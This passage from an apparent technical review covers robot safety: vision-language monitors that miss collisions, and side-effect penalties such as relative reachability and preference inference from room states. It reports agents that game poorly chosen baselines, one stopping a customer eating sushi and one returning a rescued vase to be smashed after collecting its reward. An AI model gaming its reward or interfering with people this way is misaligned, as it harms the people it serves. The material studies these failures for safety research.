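| Robot is touching the person | 39% |
| Robot is touching furniture or a wall | 21% |
| Robot is about to hit the person | 57% |
| Robot is about to hit furniture or a wall | 34% |

The models often described the wall correctly. In one clip, a wall filled the view of the camera on the robot's gripper during a collision. The model's explanation mentioned the wall but discounted it on the grounds that the robot's body was behind the camera. In other clips, the models described a doorway or wall right beside the robot but didn't count it as contact without visible overlap or bending. In about half the errors on impending scene collisions, the models attributed the problem to the person instead.

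Part of the problem is the camera views. An expert answering the same questions also did badly on scene collisions when limited to the robot's and the person's own views, because light contact leaves no visible trace in them. Adding two outside cameras helped the expert much more than the models. Depth images didn't reliably help the models either. On real recordings, GPT-5.5's estimates of the distance between robot and person correlated only weakly with the measured distances (0.24), and its accuracy was no better than chance. Its verdicts matched its own distance estimates in 49 of 50 clips, so the error came from the estimates rather than the rule.

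These models are older than the ones that Shan and colleagues tested, but the collisions with the mug rack suggest that the weakness persists. A fluent description of a hazard is therefore poor evidence that a monitor will react to it. The risk-field system divides the work more safely, using the language model to name the dangerous pair and depth measurements to locate the objects. *ShieldVLA* deserves some caution because its critic learns from safety scores that a vision-language model assigns.

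Any second channel needs the same paired tests as the reward model and, where possible, a different view. If both channels depend on one camera and a box hides the laptop from it, neither can detect the laptop.

### Penalizing disturbance without naming hazards

All these methods need a person or a model to specify what counts as a hazard. Earlier researchers tried to avoid this by penalizing any unnecessary change to the world. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract β · d(s; s′) from the reward, where d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′.

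The agent's behavior depends on the choice of baseline state, s′. If s′ is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, it takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If s′ is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing all along, the agent may undo its own work. When rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have been smashed without its help. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, and follow both possibilities forward to catch delayed damage.

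For d they use relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach every possible state:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x,

where |S| is the number of states and R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version also counts how long it takes.) Suppose a room has 10 positions and two vases, each intact or broken, for 40 states in all. Breaking one vase puts 20 of them out of reach, a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts 30 out of reach, a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, which asks only whether the baseline is still reachable, gives 1 in both cases, so after the first vase the agent has nothing more to lose.

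Such a penalty protects undisturbed features if it uses the unmasked state. If the vases are masked, broken and intact ones look the same and d is 0. The penalty does little to stop the robot from crossing a painted line, since it can step back over the line and leave no trace, or from carrying a mug over a laptop without spilling.

### When the task requires a disturbance

The main objection is that useful work changes things. Krakovna and colleagues raise it with the example of an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid making one, however large the reward. They reply that a penalty can be weighed against the task's reward. If a shortcut through a vase saves 0.8 points and an omelette earns 10, any penalty between those values protects the vase and permits the omelette. But the result again depends on the exchange rate between side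 effects and reward. If the shortcut saved 12 points, any penalty large enough to protect the vase would also prevent the omelette.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to carry out other tasks later. This gives the agent a reason to avoid further damage even when the current task requires irreversible steps.

A third reply is to find out which changes people want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have already arranged the rooms they live in. If a vase is still standing where people walk every day, they have probably been avoiding it. The method simulates how the person would have behaved under each possible reward θ, then chooses the θ that makes the observed room most likely.

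Suppose that careless people would break the vase on half their walks past it and careful people on 2%. Starting from even odds, one walk with the vase intact raises the probability of a careful person to 66%, and ten walks raise it above 99%. (These numbers are invented.)

One of the researchers' small test worlds contains a toy train that stops without a fresh battery. The robot's instructions mention only a door. Under penalties on change, including relative reachability, using up a battery counted as damage, so the robot let the train stop. With the new method, the robot inferred that people wanted the train to run, because it was running and one battery was already gone, and delivered the battery.

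The same reasoning fails for a vase that nobody would have walked near. It would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it, so the method learned almost nothing about whether it mattered, and the robot broke it. The penalties on change did protect this vase. Demonstrations leave the same gap around places the demonstrator never visits. The method also relied on known rules for how the world changes and on hand-written features such as the number of broken vases, so someone had already decided that vases might matter.

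Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as another kind of human choice, alongside demonstrations and comparisons, and gives the example of an untrodden carpet. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) trains a network to simulate backward from the observed state, and recovers fairly good behavior in simulated robot tasks from a handful of states.

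Designers of current systems tend to answer the objection more simply, by listing the disturbances that a task needs. To label their policy's own runs, Shan and colleagues list each task's target objects, the surfaces that may support them, and the contacts that the task requires, such as pressing an alarm clock's button. Contacts on the list don't count as hazards. This takes some work for every task, but people notice a forgotten entry because it produces a false alarm, whereas an entry missing from a list of hazards can go unnoticed until something breaks.
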